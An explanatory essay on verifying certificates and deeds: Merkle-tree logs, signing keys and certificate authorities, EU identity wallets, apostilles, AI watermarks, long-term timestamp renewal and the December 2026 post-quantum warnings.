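Take a log of eight records. The log's software hashes each record, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. That leaves four hashes. Repeating the step leaves two, then a single hash called the root. If Verma's marksheet is record 3, the log can prove that it is included by sending the employer three hashes:

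1. the hash of record 4
2. the combined hash of records 1 and 2
3. the combined hash of records 5 to 8

The employer's software combines the marksheet's hash with the first of these, the result with the second, and that result with the third. If the final result matches the published root, the marksheet is in the log. A different marksheet would produce a different result.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for *n* records contains log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. That is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for one million records and 30 hashes for one billion.

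The proof is reliable only if everyone is given the same root. A dishonest operator could show the Toronto employer one root and everyone else another, so outsiders need to keep copies of the root. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, which put a copy in thousands of libraries.

### Who vouches for the key

The employer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the board. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks the identity of key holders, signs a statement linking the key to the board. The employer's software comes with a list of authorities to trust.

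In October 2026, one such authority, eMudhra, turned out to have eight weak private keys, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). One should have been a random 384-bit number but was the number 4, and others were 56 and 115. The company had created the keys in April 2025, and the mistake went unnoticed for 18 months, through two independent audits. eMudhra cancelled the affected certificates within 14 hours of the discovery, but outdated software may still trust them, and they were not due to expire until 2040.

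The case is only an analogy for signed documents, because six of the keys were used to authenticate websites and two to authenticate software (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). But document signatures rely on authorities in the same way. A thief who steals the school board's key can forge that board's marksheets, but with the authority's key could pose as any board in the country.

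### Simpler measures

Many issuers don't need any of this cryptography to stop ordinary forgeries.

| Method | What a forger would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up on the issuer's own site | Alter the issuer's records, or change a detail that the site doesn't display | Stops working if the issuer closes |
| Code or web address printed on the document | Build a false site and print its address | People trust the printed address |
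| Signed file | Steal or misuse the issuer's key | Printing the file destroys the signature |
| Signed file in a public log | Misuse the key and hope that nobody notices the entry | Somebody has to watch the log |
| Direct transfer between registers | Corrupt the source register or pose as the applicant | Both offices need compatible systems |

A look-up page is the cheapest way to start. It should show the marks, unlike the bank's page in the Busan case, which confirmed only a serial number. Each marksheet's number should also be long and random. If Verma's were 40,217, anyone could read her classmate's marksheet by typing 40,218.

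A printed code is riskier because the forger controls everything on the page. A QR code on a false marksheet can open the forger's own website, showing the board's crest, Verma's name and a green tick. The employer should find the board's website independently and type the code in. A better design puts the digitally signed marks inside the QR code, so that an app holding the board's public key can check them without visiting any website, even from a printed copy.

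Direct transfer leaves no document to forge. Verma gives her consent, and the board's register sends her marks to the employer's system. Estonian public offices have exchanged data this way since 2001 through a shared system called X-Road. However, an error in the source register reaches every office that relies on it, perhaps without the applicant ever seeing it. Matching records to people is also difficult, since a register may contain several women called Asha Verma.

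### European signatures and identity wallets

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state. A provider under state supervision must check the signer's identity, and certified hardware must protect the signing key. An organisation such as the school board would use the equivalent qualified seal, which creates a legal presumption that the file came from that organisation and has not changed. The signature doesn't replace other formalities, so a German land contract still needs a notary.

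Providers have sold qualified signatures for years. The European Digital Identity Wallet, a newer project, is a phone app for proving identity and presenting official records. By law, it must also let people make qualified signatures free of charge, at least for private purposes. In Latvia it will hold identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

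Every EU member state is supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but most will miss the deadline. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's state information systems authority (RIA), reports that three states had applied for official approval by May. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three that had delivered one. On 26 October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet supplier iGrant.io, listed 3 wallets in production, 8 in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots across 37 European jurisdictions.

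The certification rules are also unfinished. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, released a draft scheme for public comment in April, and a Latvian official told reporters in December that the European Commission was still developing the requirements. Germany will introduce its state wallet, d-you, gradually from 2027, according to the German government's *Frequently asked questions*.

Wallets from different countries don't yet work together reliably. Biometric Update describes a round of tests in which 74% of 570 trials between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 trials against the open-source model version did. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with a working wallet. The software was unfinished, and a failed exchange usually means that an honest person's record doesn't arrive, which is safer than accepting a forgery. Still, a registrar who required a wallet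 in December 2026 would turn away nearly everyone.

### Apostilles and verifiable credentials

An apostille is a certificate that allows a public document from one country to be used in another, under a 1961 Hague convention. It confirms who signed the document and in what capacity, but doesn't certify the contents. Since 2006 the convention's secretariat has promoted electronic apostilles, which the issuing authority signs digitally, and online registers where a recipient can look up an apostille. Dozens of countries have introduced at least one of these.

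Someone could detach a genuine apostille from one deed and attach it to another, and a recipient could not detect this from a register that shows only the apostille's number and date. The recipient should check whether the register also identifies the underlying document. An electronic apostille on a scan protects the scan from later changes, but the paper could already have been false when someone scanned it.

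Verifiable credentials are signed records that software can read. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published version 2.0 of its standard in 2025, and the European wallets use closely related formats. The main advantage of these credentials over a signed PDF is that the holder can reveal one fact at a time. The board hashes each item on the marksheet separately, together with a random number, and signs the list of hashes. Verma sends the employer her mathematics mark and its random number. The employer's software hashes the two together and finds the result in the signed list. The employer sees only an unreadable hash for her date of birth.

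### Marks on AI output

The methods so far mark genuine records. A different approach marks the output of generative models, so that software can recognise it later.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces the word "watermark" to thirteenth-century Italian papermakers, who used wire shapes to mark each sheet as authentic. An AI watermark is a hidden statistical pattern showing that something is artificial, so its technical requirement is the opposite of that for a mark of authenticity. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026), a digital signature should break when anybody alters the file, while an AI watermark should survive alteration. Google adds an AI watermark called SynthID to the output of its commercial AI products.

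Content Credentials use signatures instead, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of media and technology companies. A camera or program attaches a signed history of how the file was made and changed. The signature shows which key signed the history and that nobody has edited it since, but not whether the history was true when it was recorded. Susser and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the cryptography can provide assurance that this information is accurate.

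Anyone can strip Content Credentials from a file, and a screenshot doesn't include them. Watermarks are harder to remove, but many forgeries never had one, because some providers don't add them, people can run models on their own computers, and a forger can use ordinary editing software instead of a generator. Susser and colleagues explain that images have plenty of room for a watermark, while text has much less. If an AI agent changes only a name and an account number in a PDF, the new text has almost no room for one.

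A missing watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a scan is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 scans are AI forgeries, 60 of them come from tools that add a watermark, and half of those watermarks survive. The office would find 30 forgeries by their watermarks, leaving 70 among the 9,970 unmarked scans. So 0.7% of the unmarked scans would be forged, compared with 1% of all scans. Even much higher rates of watermarking and survival would leave most of the doubt.

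Finding a mark is much more informative, but it doesn't prove fraud, because an applicant might have used an AI tool to straighten or brighten a photograph of a real letter. The clerk should ask for the original and contact the issuer.

The absence of an issuer's signature can be strong evidence of forgery, however. If the board has signed every marksheet since 2026, an unsigned file dated 2027 is suspicious, because a genuine one should have a signature and the applicant can easily get a signed copy. The same reasoning would work for AI marks only if every genuine document carried a credential.

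### What a valid signature leaves open

A clerk at the board may type 91 instead of 71, and the board will sign the marksheet with the error in it. A bribed official can enter a false mark deliberately. In both cases, every check in Toronto would succeed, though the log would record that the board issued the marksheet and when, which helps an investigator later.

A personal signature on a deed proves less, because it shows only that someone used Margaret Hale's key. If an impostor enrolled with a forged passport, the provider gave him a valid key in her name, and every deed he signs with it will pass verification. As with electronic wills, the signature also can't show whether a relative used her PIN or pressured her into signing. An official who receives a signed deed should still ask how the provider identified Hale and whether anyone independent spoke to her.

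### Keeping a deed checkable for decades

Most digital signatures, such as those a browser checks when it loads a website, only need to be reliable for minutes or months, but a court may need to verify the signature on a deed 35 years later. By then the signing company may have closed, someone may have stolen its key, and mathematicians may have broken the algorithm.

Suppose a thief copies a conveyancer's private key on 1 March 2030. He can then set his computer's clock to 2026 and sign a deed that appears to date from that year. From then on, even a genuine signature made with that key is suspect if it has no independent timestamp. One with a trusted timestamp from 2026 is still good evidence, because the thief can't obtain a trusted timestamp for a past date.

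The timestamp is itself a signature, however, and will age too. An archive can deal with this by renewing it:

1. When the deed is signed, the archive saves the signature, the certificates behind it and proof that they were valid that day.
2. A timestamp authority stamps the whole bundle.
3. Before that timestamp's algorithm becomes weak, the archive obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, over the bundle and the old timestamp.
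4. The archive repeats the third step for as long as anyone may need the deed.

With a renewal every ten years, a deed signed in 2026 and disputed in 2061 would have three extra timestamps. If the hash function is weakening as well, the archive has to hash the deed again with a stronger function, since a new timestamp on the old hash would still rely on the weaker one. Renewal takes little work because an archive can put a million deeds in one Merkle tree and renew the timestamp on the root.

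Renewing late doesn't work. If the algorithm fails in 2041 and the archive notices in 2042, nobody can tell a genuine signature from 2026 from a recent forgery unless other evidence fixes the date. A root printed in a newspaper could fix it, even with the signature algorithm broken, because it depends only on the hash function and on surviving copies of the newspaper.

### The warnings of December 2026

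On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers). The NSA attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, according to the release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards institute. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*,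 criticises the government for also refusing to say which algorithms are weak.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves but not for RSA, an older method, or the larger curve P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already recommended P-384 and large RSA keys before the discoveries.

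Hurst's explanation fits the recommendations but leaves an oddity, which Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* The NSA allows 2048-bit RSA keys in older systems but not P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, which experts had rated as stronger. Chrome and Mozilla have also announced moves away from P-256, which makes Valsorda's reading more likely, though there could be an innocent reason for the NSA's choice, such as a lack of old systems that need P-256. We can't tell from this how much an attack would cost, but breaking a P-256 key is probably not yet cheap, since Chrome still accepts them from individual websites.

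The statement changes very little for a clerk checking a signed marksheet now, because the method is secret and someone forging a payslip has far easier options. The statement does not justify refusing signed files or going back to judging scans by eye.

Hash functions also seem safe. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. If the findings don't affect that standard, they shouldn't affect the hashes in a public log either. This is an inference, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention hash functions.

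The warning matters most for records that must last. A forger who can break a signature algorithm in 2040 can produce a deed dated 2026, and a court will have to decide whether it is real. Security engineers have usually treated signatures as less urgent than encryption, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later but can't impersonate a website in the past. That reasoning doesn't apply to deeds, because a forger can backdate them. Land registries and notarial archives should find out which algorithms protect their files and renew the timestamps with a post-quantum algorithm, starting with any records that rely on 256-bit curves. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027.

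Registries may need longer because some keys are stored in hardware. Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. Identity and signing cards can have similar limits, and a state can't always remove those limits with an update. In 2017 a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards led the government to suspend the cards' certificates until the holders had renewed them.

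Post-quantum algorithms may also become less secure over time. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. For a deed that has to last until 2061, an archive could also add two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would need to break both.

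### Giving old paper a date

Hale signed her deed on paper in 1991, so it has no digital signature or timestamp. The solicitors can scan it now, hash the scan and obtain a timestamp. If they do so in December 2026, nobody can later alter the scan and pass off the result as the 2026 version.

The timestamp doesn't show whether the deed was altered in the preceding 35 years. If a forger added the right of way in 2025, the solicitors would be timestamping a forgery. John Drewe's false records would also have received valid timestamps if the museums had scanned their archives after he planted them. The hash should therefore come with a signed note of where the deed had been, who scanned it and what condition it was in. A second person should count the pages, since the copy used throughout *Khatun v Hasan* was missing one.

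The solicitors also have to keep the original scan file, because scanning the same sheet again gives slightly different pixels and so a completely different hash. To someone who didn't know this, the mismatch would look like evidence of tampering. The solicitors should keep the paper as well, because the timestamped scan contains no ink to test.

Earlier copies are more useful as evidence than any copy an office can make today. A backup tape or microfilm reliably dated to 2015 rules out a forgery made with today's image generators, which a scan from 2026 can't do. Offices should check whether old backups contain the only dated copies of important records before throwing them away.

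### Cost, privacy and people without a digital identity

The computing costs almost nothing. Most of the money goes on protecting the key, checking identities, answering questions from the public and renewing timestamps, and these costs don't shrink much for a small issuer. If they came to £100,000 a year, an exam board that issues a million marksheets would pay 10p for each, while a parish that issues 200 baptism certificates would pay £500 for each. Small issuers need a shared service, or they can confirm records by telephone instead.

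Public logs can leak private information if their designers are careless. Suppose the board hashed only Verma's name and her marks in five subjects, each from 0 to 100. There are about 10.5 billion possible sets of marks. A computer that tried a billion a second would find the one that matches the logged hash within 11 seconds. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this. It also helps with deletion, because if the board erases the record and its random number, the hash stays in the log but nobody can connect it to Verma.

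An issuer can see who looks up a record on its site, so the board would learn where Verma had applied for jobs. An employer can check a signed file without contacting the board, except to ask whether the file has been withdrawn. If Verma shows two employers the same signed credential from her wallet, they can compare signatures and recognise her, even if she revealed only one mark. To prevent this, issuers can give her a batch of differently signed copies to use once each. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups think the safeguards aren't ready and fear that the wallet will make people easier to track.

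Someone with no smartphone, passport or fixed address may be unable to get a digital identity. This matters less for certificates than for deeds, because the issuer signs a certificate. The board can print a signed QR code on Verma's marksheet, so she needs only the paper. But Hale has to sign her own deed, and if she is 85 and has never used an app, a rule requiring a qualified signature would make her depend on whichever relative offers to help her use the phone.

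Offices will therefore need to keep accepting paper. Latvia's wallet, for example, will be optional. Forgers will use whichever route has the weaker check, so if an office verifies every signed file but still accepts plausible printouts, most of the forgeries it receives will be printouts. It can avoid this by confirming paper certificates with the issuer, at its own expense, before acting on them.
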